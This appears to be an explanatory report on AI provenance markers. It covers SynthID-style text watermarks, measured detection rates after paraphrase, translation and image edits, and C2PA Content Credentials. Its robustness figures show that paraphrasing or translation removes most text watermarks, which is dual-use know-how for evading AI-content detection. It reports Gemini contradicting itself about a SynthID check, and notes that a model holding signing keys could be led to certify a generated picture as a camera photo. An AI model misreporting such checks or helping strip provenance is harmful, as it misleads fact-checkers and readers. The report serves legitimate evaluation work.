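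3. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities. With three scoring functions it draws eight, and the same token can appear more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score on the first function wins, and a random choice settles ties.
5. The four winners compete on the second function and the last two on the third. The final winner becomes the next token.

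If the eight candidates after "cold and" were four copies of "grey", three of "overcast" and one of "wet", any of the three words could win. The winner tends to have more 1s than a token drawn without a tournament. The detector recreates the scoring functions and averages the scores of all the tokens in the text. Unmarked text should average about 0.5 and marked text somewhat more.

The published experiments generally used 30 tournament rounds. Extra rounds add evidence, but each leaves less randomness in the choice of word, so later rounds contribute less. When one next word is almost certain, nearly all the candidates are that word, so the tournament makes little difference.

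The main advantage of this method is that it preserves the quality of the text. Green-list software makes green words more likely than the model would. In a tournament of pairs, each token keeps the probability the model assigned it, averaged over all possible seeds. Google tested this on about 20 million Gemini responses, half of them watermarked. Between the two halves, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant.

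A tournament does not protect the watermark against editing, because changing one token still changes the seed for the next four. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that edits such as paraphrasing by a language model weaken the watermark, though they note that a paraphrase usually changes the text significantly. They also list deliberate removal as a weakness of this kind of watermark.

Anthropic similarly says that light editing probably won't completely remove Claude's watermark but that replacing every word will. It says the watermark uses the key and "a few words that come before", but doesn't say how many. The four-word column in the table above is therefore a reasonable guide to how edits affect Claude's text, but not a measurement.

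### Detection rates after paraphrase and back-translation

In a recent test, Schäfer and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, continue web pages for 200 tokens, and then had GPT-4o-mini reword each passage while keeping its meaning and tone. They set the detectors to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked English passages.

Paraphrasing reduced detection of SynthID-Text from 99.9% to 42.3%, and of a green-list watermark from 99.9% to 19.9%. With the detectors set to allow 5% false alarms, the detection rates after paraphrasing rose to 60.7% and 39.4%, respectively.

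Schäfer and colleagues were comparing these watermarks with one of their own, so an independent check is helpful. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) introduced WaterPark, an open benchmark for the robustness of text watermarks. According to *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026), SynthID-Text's detection rate in that benchmark fell from 99.8% to 49.8% under moderate paraphrasing, close to Schäfer and colleagues' newer result. A single paraphrase by ChatGPT lowered the detection rates of all ten watermarks tested to below 30%.

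These rates also varied widely in the benchmark depending on which model wrote the text. Under the same conditions, the detector found the green-list watermark in 85.8% of texts from one model and 33.4% from another. A rate from one experiment is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a particular newspaper article still has its watermark. *Watermarking* (2026) similarly notes that a confidence interval around a benchmark average guarantees nothing about the next item.

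*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested whether a watermark survives paraphrasing and whether paraphrasing makes unmarked text look marked. The watermark is designed for models that use only some of their internal parts for each token. After the language model Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased watermarked texts, the detector still found the watermark in 34.9% of those from one model and 57.0% of those from another. It flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts paraphrased in the same way, so nearly all of those detections were real.

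Tamim and Khan reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Their detector found the SynthID-Text watermark in only 6 of 30 unedited passages, and paraphrasing those six hid it in 58 of 59 attempts. Because the detector missed 80% of the watermarks before any editing, the experiment is weak evidence of how editing affects a well-configured watermark. They also tested an open reimplementation of SynthID-Text, not Google's own system.

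Older results were more encouraging. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, had volunteers rewrite watermarked text to try to remove the watermark. The detector could still usually find it after about 800 tokens, even when set to wrongly flag only 1 in 100,000 unmarked texts. The researchers attribute this to people and models reusing words and phrases when they paraphrase, since each reused phrase keeps its part of the pattern. On this view, paraphrasing mostly increases the amount of text the detector needs.

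That study used a one-word window and a fairly strong bonus, both of which help a watermark survive paraphrase. Its machine paraphrases came from GPT-3.5 and a specialised older model, and newer models may reuse fewer phrases. But the effect of length has held up with a newer model. When Gloaguen and colleagues paraphrased their marked texts with GPT-5-mini, detection fell, but it recovered with longer texts.

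The 2023 study also looked at a common edit, in which someone pastes AI text into a longer document of their own. If 150 marked words from the worked example end up in a 600-word article, the marked passage alone has a z of 6.1, but the 450 unmarked words dilute the score for the whole article to about 3.1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore built a detector that searches for the stretch of text with the highest score. Searching gives unmarked text more chances to score highly by luck, so this detector needs its own threshold.

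Researchers often test watermarks with back-translation, in which software translates a text into another language and then back again. This is much easier for a watermark to survive than the one-way translation the newspaper editor wants, because many of the original words and phrases return on the way back.

*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to watermark its text when instructed, and measured how well the watermarks survived rewriting. It used AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a marked text above an unmarked one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.99 before rewriting, and translating the text into French and back lowered it by at most 0.065. Having a model summarise the text and then expand the summary lowered it more, to 0.597 for one of the three watermarks tested.

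One-way translation removes nearly all trace of a watermark. Schäfer and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in 2.3% of the German translations and 2.5% of the French ones, using a detector that flags 1% of unmarked English text. These rates are so close to the false alarm rate that the detector is practically useless on translations.

The detector for UnbiasedWM, a word-based watermark in the same test, flagged 17% of the German translations. Some of the pattern may have survived, but the researchers set their thresholds on English and translated only marked texts, so the detector might also have flagged unmarked German.

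**Detection before any edit.** The rates near 100% for unedited text are probably optimistic for a commercial assistant. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested SynthID-Text on 200-token passages from a version of Llama-3.2-3B trained to follow instructions. The watermark was detected in 71.8% of passages when allowing one false alarm in 1,000 texts, and in 50.3% when allowing one in 100,000.

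The stricter thresholds explain part of the difference. The extra training may explain some of the rest, since Dathathri and colleagues note that training models on human feedback can make their word choices more predictable. OpenAI's detector missed about one in five unedited passages of 200 tokens, which also suggests that laboratory figures overstate how well watermark detection works. If so, a paraphrase would start from a weaker watermark than the one Schäfer and colleagues began with.

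Chen and colleagues propose marking words in pairs, which uses more of the model's freedom of choice. This raised detection at the strictest threshold from 50.3% to 73.2%. They also report that the watermark withstands edits better, but it still depends on particular words, so it has no way to survive translation. *CORE-BREW* (2026), which also proposes a stronger watermark, acknowledges that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most token-based watermarks, including its own.

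### Watermarks based on meaning

Some researchers have tried to tie the watermark's secret pattern to a text's meaning. They use an *embedding*, a list of numbers calculated from a word or passage so that similar meanings get similar numbers. If the pattern depends on these numbers, replacing "flooded" with "submerged" should change the detection score only slightly.

Schäfer and colleagues designed a watermark called DEW. For each new word, the software calculates one embedding for the preceding words and another for each candidate. It scrambles both with secret random numbers and measures how closely they line up. It then raises the scores of candidates that line up well and lowers the scores of the rest. Since the embedding for the preceding words comes from a multilingual model, a German translation should produce similar numbers and keep some of the pattern.

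The table compares DEW, at the stronger of two settings, with three other meaning-based watermarks and with SynthID-Text. Detection rates are for 200-token texts at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column shows how much more often a judge (GPT-4o-mini) preferred the watermarked text to an unmarked one, so a negative number means it preferred the unmarked text more often.

| Watermark | Detected after paraphrase | After translation into German | After translation into French | Time to write one text | Preference for marked text |
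|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 4.3 s | −0.2 points |
| DEW | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% | 4.8 s | −10.8 points |
| SIR | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% | 7.2 s | −26.1 points |
| ATW | 64.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 10.2 s | −4.8 points |
| k-SemStamp | 24.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 56.8 s | +8.8 points |

DEW does well on translation, and its detection rate for German translations rises to 90.4% if 5% false alarms are allowed. Its designers caution that the nominal false alarm rates apply only to English. Until the detector is tested on unwatermarked German text, we can't tell how many of those detections come from the watermark.

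The other results show that basing a watermark on meaning does not always help it survive editing. ATW survived paraphrasing best but was almost entirely lost in translation. k-SemStamp, which chooses whole sentences by their meaning, did worse than SynthID-Text on every edit tested, and generating text with it took about 15 times as long as generating text without a watermark.

Quality is probably the bigger obstacle for companies. Google could deploy SynthID-Text partly because users couldn't tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text. DEW's weaker setting reduces the loss in preference to 4.6 points, but it also lowers the detection rate after paraphrasing to 35.2%, below SynthID-Text's.

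*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes a method meant to avoid this loss. The software generates several complete answers, converts the meaning of each into a code, and uses a secret key to choose one. Every answer is one the model might have given anyway. An edit that preserves the meaning should preserve the code, and with it the watermark. The company has to pay for several answers to deliver one. The method reaches high confidence by combining evidence from a batch of outputs, so it would be better suited to checking an account that posts hundreds of articles than to checking a single article.

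Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, add a signature by shifting the model's internal calculations in a fixed random direction as it writes. To detect the signature, they run the text back through the same model and look for traces of the shift. The signature survived rewriting by a paraphrasing program better than a green-list watermark did. But the detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company couldn't easily give fact-checkers a copy. It was also slightly less accurate on paraphrased human writing.

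All these methods can only use choices that are left to the model, and editing leaves fewer of them. When a user asks for a story about a flood, the model can choose the town, the characters and the ending, and a meaning-based watermark can use those choices. A reporter who asks Claude to translate her article has already decided what it says. Claude can still choose between near-synonyms, but meaning-based watermarks are designed to give near-synonyms similar scores. These watermarks would therefore probably be weakest on the translations and light rewrites that an editing assistant produces. Schäfer and colleagues list text with few free choices among the cases that need further study.

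### Image watermarks under cropping, compression and AI editing

An image watermark is spread across many pixels, and its detector adds up evidence from the whole picture, so cropping does less harm than an equivalent edit to text. Cropping a standard 3:2 photograph to a square keeps two-thirds of the pixels. If the pattern is spread evenly, a detection score of 10 would fall to about 8.2 (10 × √⅔). A paraphrase that erased the watermark from one-third of the positions in a text would lower the same score to 6.7, because the altered words stay in the text and dilute the score.

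This calculation assumes that the detector can still line up its pattern with the picture. Cropping moves the edges and resizing changes the scale, so designers must build watermarks that detectors can find at different positions and sizes. The photograph is often resized as well as cropped, because software shrinks large uploads.

Compression can also weaken an invisible watermark, because formats such as JPEG make files smaller by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and the watermark has to consist of changes that are hard to notice too. A stronger pattern survives compression better but is more likely to show. Each time someone saves the picture again at low quality, a little more of the pattern may be lost.

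Whether a watermark survives AI editing depends on which program makes the new file. If the assistant uses an ordinary cropping tool to make a picture square, the tool copies the remaining pixels, and most of the watermark should stay. If it sends the picture to an image-generating model, that model may redraw the whole picture, including parts the user never asked to change. The new picture can look identical to the old one even if every pixel has a different value. A request for a square picture would not make the model reproduce the watermark's invisible pattern.

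Outsiders have trouble measuring how well deployed watermarks survive editing. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reported that Google's SynthID detectors for images and audio return only a yes-or-no answer. A researcher can edit 1,000 pictures and count how many answers change, but can't see whether a watermark that is still detected is strong or only just detectable. The open version of SynthID-Text provides detection scores, which is one reason the evidence on text is better. OpenAI warns that ordinary edits can degrade its image watermark but gives no rates.

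Meaning-based watermarks work for AI illustrations because the software can generate several pictures and choose one whose content carries the right code. A press photograph has to show the scene as it was, so the photographer's agency can only put its watermark in the pixels.

### Edits that leave a model something to preserve

An assistant can't see the watermark in the text or picture it receives, but it can often avoid damaging the watermark by changing only what the user asked for. The table shows what probably remains after common edits, assuming the text has a word-based watermark.

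| Edit | What probably remains | How the assistant can help |
|---|---|---|
| Move text into another file format | All of the watermark | Leave the wording alone |
| Correct spelling and grammar | Most of it | Correct only the mistakes |
| Cut paragraphs or take an excerpt | The pattern in the remaining text, if enough is left | Keep passages whole |
| Paraphrase | Some of it, often too little to detect in a short text | Keep sentences that don't need changing |
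| Summarise | Very little | Hardly at all, except by quoting |
| Translate | Nothing | It can't |
| Crop a picture | Most of it, if the software copies the pixels | Use an ordinary cropping tool |
| Redraw a picture with an image model | Uncertain, possibly nothing | Redraw only when the edit requires it |

Moving text between formats does not remove a watermark, because the pattern is in the words themselves. Anthropic says Claude's watermark stays in the text when someone copies and pastes it. If an assistant retypes a whole article to fix a few errors and repeats the other words exactly, the original company's detector will still find the pattern in those words, even if a different company's model did the proofreading.

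Many assistants asked to check grammar also smooth sentences, improve a few adjectives and write a new opening line. Scattered edits like these do the most damage to a watermark per word changed. The user didn't request them, so instructing assistants to edit lightly would also help writers who have never heard of watermarks.

Suppose the English article about the flood is 600 words long and has a watermark like the one in the worked example, but with a four-word window. The article's z is 12.2. If the editor asks Claude to fix the grammar and Claude changes 12 words, at least 540 positions stay intact and z is still about 11. If she asks for a Spanish version, z falls to about zero however carefully Claude translates.

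## What happens to Content Credentials when a file is edited

A translated article loses its watermark, but it could keep a signed record of where it came from. This record, called a Content Credential, is stored alongside the content, so software can extend it even after an edit changes every word or pixel. But copying the old record into the new file isn't enough, because that record describes the old version.

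### The parts of the record

C2PA published version 2.3 of its specification in December 2025. It builds a Content Credential from these parts:

- An *assertion* is one labelled statement about the file, such as the camera's model, the location, a small preview image or an edit.
- A *claim* is a list of assertions with a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and any change to the data changes the code.
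- A *claim signature* is the cryptographic signature that a camera or program puts on the claim.
- A *manifest* holds one claim with its assertions and signature.
- A *manifest store* holds all the manifests for a file. The last of them, the *active manifest*, describes the file as it is now.

One assertion, the *hard binding*, ties the manifest to the file. For the flood picture, it contains a hash of the file's data, excluding the part that holds the manifest store. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches that hash. If they also change the hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature fails. To pass all three checks, they would have to sign a new claim with their own key.

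The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the manifest. The claim separates assertions the signer made from those it gathered, such as a caption the photographer typed. Many cameras also write the location into ordinary metadata outside the manifest. The hash can reveal tampering with that metadata, but the signer takes responsibility for the location only if the signer repeats it in its own assertion.

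Readers also need a reason to trust the signer. C2PA (2025) preferred existing standards to new ones, so it uses X.509 certificates, which websites also use to prove their identity. A *validator*, the software that checks a credential, tries to trace the signer's certificate to an authority on a trust list. A manifest without a trusted time-stamp stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.

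### One edit from camera to export

Suppose the newspaper editor asks an AI tool to remove a traffic cone from the flood picture. Newspapers usually forbid this kind of retouching in news photographs, so readers would want to know about it. If the camera and the tool both follow the standard, the record grows as follows:

1. The camera writes the first manifest. It contains a "created" action, a source type showing that a camera captured the picture, a preview image, the location and a hash of the picture. The camera signs it.
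2. The AI tool opens the file, validates the camera's manifest and keeps the results.
3. An image model replaces the cone with floodwater.
4. On export, the tool starts a second manifest. An *ingredient* assertion lists the original picture as the parent, with hashes of the camera's manifest and signature and the results from step 2.
5. The tool lists its actions. The first must be "opened", which points to the ingredient. An "edited" action covers the removal of the cone, and its source type can show that a generative model made the new pixels.
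6. The tool hashes the new picture, signs its claim, and saves both manifests in the new file with its own last.

Developers could easily choose the wrong C2PA action for erasing the cone. "Removed" means taking out a separate ingredient, such as a logo that someone had placed on the picture. The cone was never a separate file, so "edited" fits better, and the tool can add a description of what it did. The tool can also declare that its list of actions is complete. Without that declaration, readers may assume it made other changes too.

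C2PA's implementation guidance recommends that tools write a manifest at each significant event, such as an export, rather than for every small change, because signing takes time and a long chain of manifests is harder to validate.

The choice of "parent" matters when a model redraws the whole picture. C2PA has another relationship, "input to", for material that a user gives a generative model, such as a prompt or a seed image. A tool that fills in the gap left by the cone should list the photograph as the parent, but one that generates a whole new picture could reasonably record a new AI image with the photograph as its input. That would be more accurate, since none of the new pixels came from the camera, but companies may prefer to call the result an edited photograph.

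The camera's preview image stays in its manifest, so anyone with suitable software can still see the cone. This helps a fact-checker, but it could endanger a witness whose face the editor had removed.

Readers can't check the whole chain because the camera's hash covers the original pixels, which the edited file no longer contains. Unless someone supplies the original, a validator can confirm the camera's signature but must rely on the AI tool's statement that the picture it opened matched the camera's record. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) advises against relying on Content Credentials yet for journalism or legal evidence.

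### What a validator reports

C2PA defines three levels of manifest. A *well-formed* manifest follows the specification's rules. A *valid* one also has a working signature, made while the signer's certificate was in force. A *trusted* one also comes from a signer on one of the validator's trust lists. The validator then compares the hash in the manifest with the picture.

The AI tool could return the picture without the cone in four different states:

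| What the tool did | What the validator finds | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a new manifest with the original as parent | Signatures work, the hash matches | A camera took the original, and an AI tool edited it |
| Copied the old manifest onto the new picture | The hash doesn't match | The picture and the record don't belong together |
| Wrote no manifest | Nothing to check | Nothing |
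| Wrote a new manifest and left out the original | Signature works, the hash matches | An AI tool handled the file |

If software follows an instruction to "preserve the metadata" by copying the old manifest into the edited file, the manifest no longer matches the file. The validator rejects it, but the mismatch doesn't show whether someone altered the picture or attached the wrong record. C2PA discourages programs from showing the contents of such a manifest and requires a warning if they do. Even saving the picture again at a lower quality causes a mismatch, because the hash covers the file's data, not its appearance. A mismatched manifest may be worse for the photographer than a missing one, since a warning on a genuine picture suggests tampering.

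If the file has no manifest, the validator can look for one elsewhere, such as at a web address in the file's other metadata or in a separate file with the same name. If it finds nothing, it reports no error. When somebody later opens the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program notes that the ingredient's provenance is unknown.

The last result is easy to miss because every check passes. In its guidance, C2PA advises against replacing an existing record, but recognizes that a publisher may want to remove the capture and editing details and leave only its own information. A company that relies on re-marking alone would routinely produce this result.

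Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* doesn't mention ingredients, so it is unclear whether a press photograph cropped by Claude would keep its history. On the same page, Anthropic says its checker for Claude's credentials reads only the attached credential, not the file itself. If that is literally true, the checker can't compare hashes, so it wouldn't detect that someone had copied a genuine Claude credential onto another picture.

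### Redaction and update manifests

C2PA lets software remove a single assertion from a file's record and keep the rest, a process it calls *redaction*. For example, a photographer could remove the location from a photo's record to hide where she was standing.

The software deletes the location assertion from the camera's manifest or overwrites its contents with zeros. It then adds a new manifest whose claim lists the missing assertion. C2PA strongly recommends also including a "redacted" action, which can give a reason. The standard reasons are personal information, invalid data, trade secrets and confidential government information.

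The camera's signature stays valid after the location is redacted because the camera signed the claim, which holds a hash of the location assertion and not the location itself. When a validator finds that an assertion is missing, it checks the newer manifest's list of redactions. It accepts the omission if the assertion is on the list and rejects the claim if it isn't. The assertion's label stays in the record, so readers can see what kind of information is missing.

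If a location is removed but its hash remains, someone could use the hash to test guesses about the location. Software can prevent this by adding random data to each assertion before hashing it, but this works only if the random data is removed along with the location.

C2PA forbids redacting two kinds of assertion: the list of actions, which readers need to understand the file's history, and the hard binding, which they need to check its integrity. The newspaper therefore can't use redaction to hide the removal of the cone. It could redact the photographer's location or a preview image, and C2PA leaves readers and their software to judge whether that was acceptable.

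Adobe's *c2pa 0.82.1* (2026), a software library, includes a working example that signs an Apollo 17 photograph of the Earth with an invented camera model and a set of GPS coordinates. The program then redacts these details, gives personal information as the reason, and confirms that the file still counts as trusted. It can't redact the coordinates alone, because they share an assertion with the camera's make and model.

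Adobe's program records the redaction in an *update manifest*, which is used when only the provenance record changes. It has no hash of the content and must have exactly one parent. It can list only four kinds of action: opening a file, publishing it, editing its metadata and redacting assertions. To check the picture, the validator follows the parents back to the most recent *standard manifest*, which contains a hash of the content. Any edit to the picture, such as a crop, needs a new standard manifest. An update manifest can also supply a trusted time-stamp if the camera was offline when it signed the picture.

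Redacting an assertion that contains the location doesn't remove a second copy from the file's ordinary metadata, so the tool has to delete that copy separately. If the camera's hash covers the ordinary metadata, deleting the copy breaks the match, and the tool then needs a standard manifest with a new hash.

### Finding a lost record

If a program strips the flood picture's credential, a reader may still be able to recover it through the agency's watermark, which C2PA calls a *soft binding*. Before publishing, the agency stores a copy of the picture's manifests in an online repository and puts an identifier in the watermark. The reader's software can later extract the identifier and use it to request that copy.

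A *fingerprint* can do the same job without adding anything to the picture. Software calculates it from the picture's appearance, so a resized copy should have a similar fingerprint to the original. Different pictures that look alike can also have similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person compare the results. Fingerprints can also help detect a copied watermark. If someone put the agency's watermark on a different picture, the fingerprint in the stored record would not match that picture.

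The recovered record describes the picture that the agency stored, not the copy the reader found. If the newspaper later cropped the picture and removed the cone, the record won't include either change. The reader has to compare the two pictures to notice the changes.

Recovering an earlier manifest can also expose a false one. In an example from C2PA's guidance, someone replaces the manifest on an old video of civil unrest to pass it off as recent. A news producer looks up the video through its soft binding, finds a manifest with an earlier time-stamp, and decides not to trust the new one. The lookup works only because the video's original maker had stored a copy of the manifest, a step C2PA treats as optional.

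An AI tool could run the same search when a user uploads a picture without a credential. Since version 2.2, from May 2025, an ingredient assertion has had fields to note that software recovered its manifest through a soft binding. The tool could therefore include the camera's record in the new file and show how it found that record.

Recovery can also undo a redaction. If the repository still holds the full record, a stranger could use the watermark to find the location that the photographer removed from the file. C2PA recommends that repositories let creators redact or remove their records and decide which ones the public can search.

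### Plain text and translation

Content Credentials already worked with PDFs before November 2023, when version 1.4 added formats such as Word documents and e-books. Version 2.3 extended them to plain text, so a record can now stay with a caption when someone copies and pastes it.

The software converts each byte of the manifest store into one of 256 invisible characters, called variation selectors, and adds these characters to the text. A 5,000-byte manifest store would add about 5,000 invisible characters to the agency's 30-word caption.

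In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) raised this scheme with the committee responsible for Unicode, the standard for digital characters. They wrote that it uses valid characters but breaks the rules for combining them, and that the EU's marking duty might explain the urgency. They acknowledged that its design was unlikely to disrupt text search or display. The EU Code later called for only a watermark on free-form text, so its signatories have little reason to adopt the scheme.

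The newer version 2.4 of the C2PA specification has three methods for text: invisible characters for plain text, a block inside a comment for source code and similar formats, and a tag in the header for web pages. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports all three. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library, C2PA reserves the invisible characters for cases where no other method is feasible.

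A text record is much more fragile than a watermark. Its hash covers all the visible text, so changing "flooded" to "submerged" causes a mismatch. If a reader copies only one paragraph, the validator must reject the record, though it should report if the text looks like a fragment of a longer text.

Translation changes the text completely, so copying the invisible characters onto the Spanish caption would be the same error as copying the camera's manifest onto the edited photograph. But the assistant's software could preserve the caption's history by writing a new manifest that lists the English caption as the parent and records a "translated" action, which C2PA defines as a change to the content's language.

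This would also help a reporter who writes an article in English and has Claude translate it into Spanish. If she signed the original, the translation could show that an AI produced it from her signed text. The same method works for a Word document or a PDF, without adding thousands of invisible characters to the text. The assistant's software has to read the original record and attach a new one to the translation, because the model can't create a signature by generating text.

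### Evidence on how often records survive

There are few good measurements of how often Content Credentials are retained. C2PA's guidance says metadata is commonly lost on social media but doesn't estimate how often. It links to a 2019 survey of news sites and notes that many publishers, including the New York Times, were removing image metadata. The survey predates the first version of C2PA's specification, released in December 2021.

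The March 2026 Indicator study that IPTC reported on tested whether platforms labelled AI content. A platform could read a credential, add the correct label and then delete the credential, so the study doesn't show how many credentials survived. The ChatGPT user who found a credential missing after an upload examined only one file.

Adoption figures also don't show whether Content Credentials survive editing. According to C2PA's announcement of version 2.3, more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. But a company can count as an adopter if one of its products signs new files, even if another strips existing records.

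A useful test would run signed files through each assistant, editor and platform, and sort the results into the four outcomes in the table above. Checking only whether the returned file has a credential would not distinguish a complete history from a replaced one. The same software will probably treat similar files the same way, so testers would learn more from varying the file type, edit and download route than from repeating one edit hundreds of times. They would also need to repeat the test after major updates. Without such tests, users mostly have to rely on a company's claim that its assistant preserves credentials, or check the files themselves.

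### What an agent handling files must do

AI agents often edit files by running commands or writing short programs. The image software they use may know nothing about C2PA, so the agent has to handle the record as a separate task:

1. Keep an untouched copy of the original and validate its credential before editing.
2. If the file has no credential, search for one through a watermark or fingerprint where a service is available.
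3. Make the edits and keep a log of them.
4. Write one manifest at the end. Use a standard manifest if the content changed and an update manifest if only the record did.
5. List the original as the parent, include its earlier manifests, and record the actions and any use of generative AI.
6. If someone has a good reason to withdraw a detail, redact that assertion and keep the rest.
7. Sign and time-stamp the record, then validate the finished file.
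8. Tell the user if any part of the history is missing.

An agent that follows these steps does more than the EU Code requires of companies, which is to retain metadata where feasible. It also avoids leaving an outdated record on the new picture.

An open-source signing tool has the necessary options, according to its release notes (Content Authenticity Initiative, 2026): one signs a file as a new creation, another writes an update manifest, and a third names a parent file. The tool won't combine the first option with either of the others, but the agent still has to choose correctly. If it signs the cropped flood picture as a new creation, the file will pass validation with no record of the camera.

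The company's software should build the list of actions from the commands that ran, because a model may omit a step or describe it wrongly. The software should also control the signing key. If the model could sign whatever it wrote, a user might get it to certify that a generated picture came from a camera. An agent running on a user's computer may not have a certificate from a recognised authority. It can still sign the file, but validators will report the signer as untrusted.

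Some file formats, such as BMP, can't hold a manifest, so the agent can save it as a separate file with the same name and the extension ".c2pa", and tell the user to keep the two together. If a user wants to drop the credential to save space, the agent can instead keep the file's history by compressing the manifests, or by moving them to a server and leaving their address in the picture.

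## What a marker proves after the content has been edited

Preserving a marker helps readers only if the marker still applies to the edited content. Someone who finds an AI company's mark on an article might conclude that an AI system wrote most of the text, that the ideas aren't the author's, or that the article is false. A text watermark is good evidence only that an AI system was involved.

| Conclusion | Text watermark | Content Credential with a complete list of actions |
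|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | Strong evidence | Strong evidence, if the signer is trustworthy |
| AI wrote most of the text | Weak evidence | Good evidence, if the tool recorded what it did |
| The ideas aren't the author's | Almost none | Little, unless the record includes the author's own draft |
| The content is false | None | None |

### Why a detected mark doesn't measure AI's share

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's text watermark doesn't distinguish writing from heavy editing. Google's marks on pictures and sound have the same limit. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says only that SynthID shows whether the company's models "generated or edited" a file.

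A higher detection score doesn't mean AI wrote a larger share of the text. With the simplified green-list watermark from the earlier worked example, a 100-word note written entirely by a model and a 1,600-word article in which a quarter of the positions carry the pattern would both score 5 on average.

Knowing a text's length and watermark score isn't always enough to work out how much of it AI wrote. In *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that AI's share can't be determined for green-list watermarks without knowing how freely the model could choose its words. Suppose 62.5% of an article's words are green. The model may have written half of it, with 75% of the words green in its half and 50% in the human's. Or it may have written the whole article, on a subject that left it fewer choices. Li and colleagues could accurately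 estimate the share for some other watermarks, which give each word a score on a continuous scale. SynthID-Text, the basis of Claude's watermark, was not among the three methods they studied.

A watermark shows even less about who came up with the ideas. If a student asks Claude for a thesis and an outline but writes every sentence herself, her essay has no watermark. It would have a watermark throughout if the argument were her own and Claude had only translated it.

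A provenance marker does not show that content is false. PolitiFact found Google's SynthID watermark in a picture related to the shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, which meant that Google's AI had created or edited it. The fact-checkers showed that the picture was wrong by using videos from several angles, in which Pretti was holding a phone and not his handgun. The picture may have begun as a real frame that somebody asked an AI tool to "enhance". An enhancement that changed nothing important would have left the same watermark.

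Even the first conclusion depends on how the reader learns the detector's result. When The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini to check a White House picture for SynthID, Gemini reported signs of Google's AI. When asked again, it described the same picture as "an authentic photograph". At least one of those answers was wrong, regardless of what the detector had found.

### What a flag means for 1,000 essays

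Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through a watermark detector. All the figures in this example are invented.

| How students used AI | Essays | Share flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the essay | 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |
| AI edited the essay | 300 | 40% | 120 | 180 |
| No AI | 600 | 1% | 6 | 594 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 221 | 779 |

Of the 221 flagged essays, 97% involved AI, but only 43% were AI-written. Essays that involved AI are flagged at least 40 times as often as untouched ones. But AI-written essays are flagged only about 2.4 times as often as AI-edited ones, and there are three times as many AI-edited essays as AI-written ones.

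People probably ask language models to edit text more often than to write it from scratch. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to work on the user's own text.

Reducing false positives on unmarked human writing would barely help. United Nations University argues that they are less likely than people tend to assume. If the school's detector made none, it would flag six fewer essays, and the share of flagged essays that were AI-written would rise from 43% to 44%.

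Whether the 120 edited essays count as mistakes depends on the school's rules. If the school bans AI, the detector was right about 215 of the 221 essays it flagged. If the school allows help with grammar and style, a teacher who treats a flag as proof of cheating will wrongly accuse more students than she catches. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) considers light editing both as AI text and as assistance with human text, and warns against comparing the two sets of rates as if they were ordinary error rates.

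The result also depends on how many students used AI for editing. If only 30 had, and 870 had used no AI, the same detector would flag about 116 essays, 82% of them AI-written. A school can therefore learn very little from another school's figure.

A missing flag is ambiguous too. About a quarter of the 779 unflagged essays involved AI, nearly all through editing. Only five were AI-written, assuming the cheats hand in Claude's words unchanged. If they paraphrase first and detection drops to 40%, the detector misses 60 of their 100 essays. Anthropic says AI text may also go undetected because the passage is too short, because someone mixed it into other writing, or because it came from a model or platform that didn't support marking.

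### Measuring the extent of AI editing

Researchers have tried to estimate AI's contribution from the text itself, without a watermark, but early detectors did this badly. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) ran twelve detectors on 300 human texts and on versions that five models had polished to different degrees. One detector, GLTR, wrongly flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts but 40.9% of those with "extremely minor" changes by GPT-4o. After similar polishing by Llama-2-7B, an older and smaller model, the commercial detector GPTZero flagged 64.7%.

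The detectors also had trouble telling small edits from large ones. One flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. Polishing also reduced accuracy on Arabic text. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o recognised 99.2% of human articles as human before polishing, but 87.0% after Llama-3 70B had polished them at a 25% setting.

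EditLens scores how much AI has changed a text instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Thai and colleagues had models edit human-written texts using a collection of 303 instructions, and measured how much each result differed from the original. They trained a detector to predict that difference from the edited text alone. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. Three of the four researchers worked at Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection, but other researchers have since built on their data.

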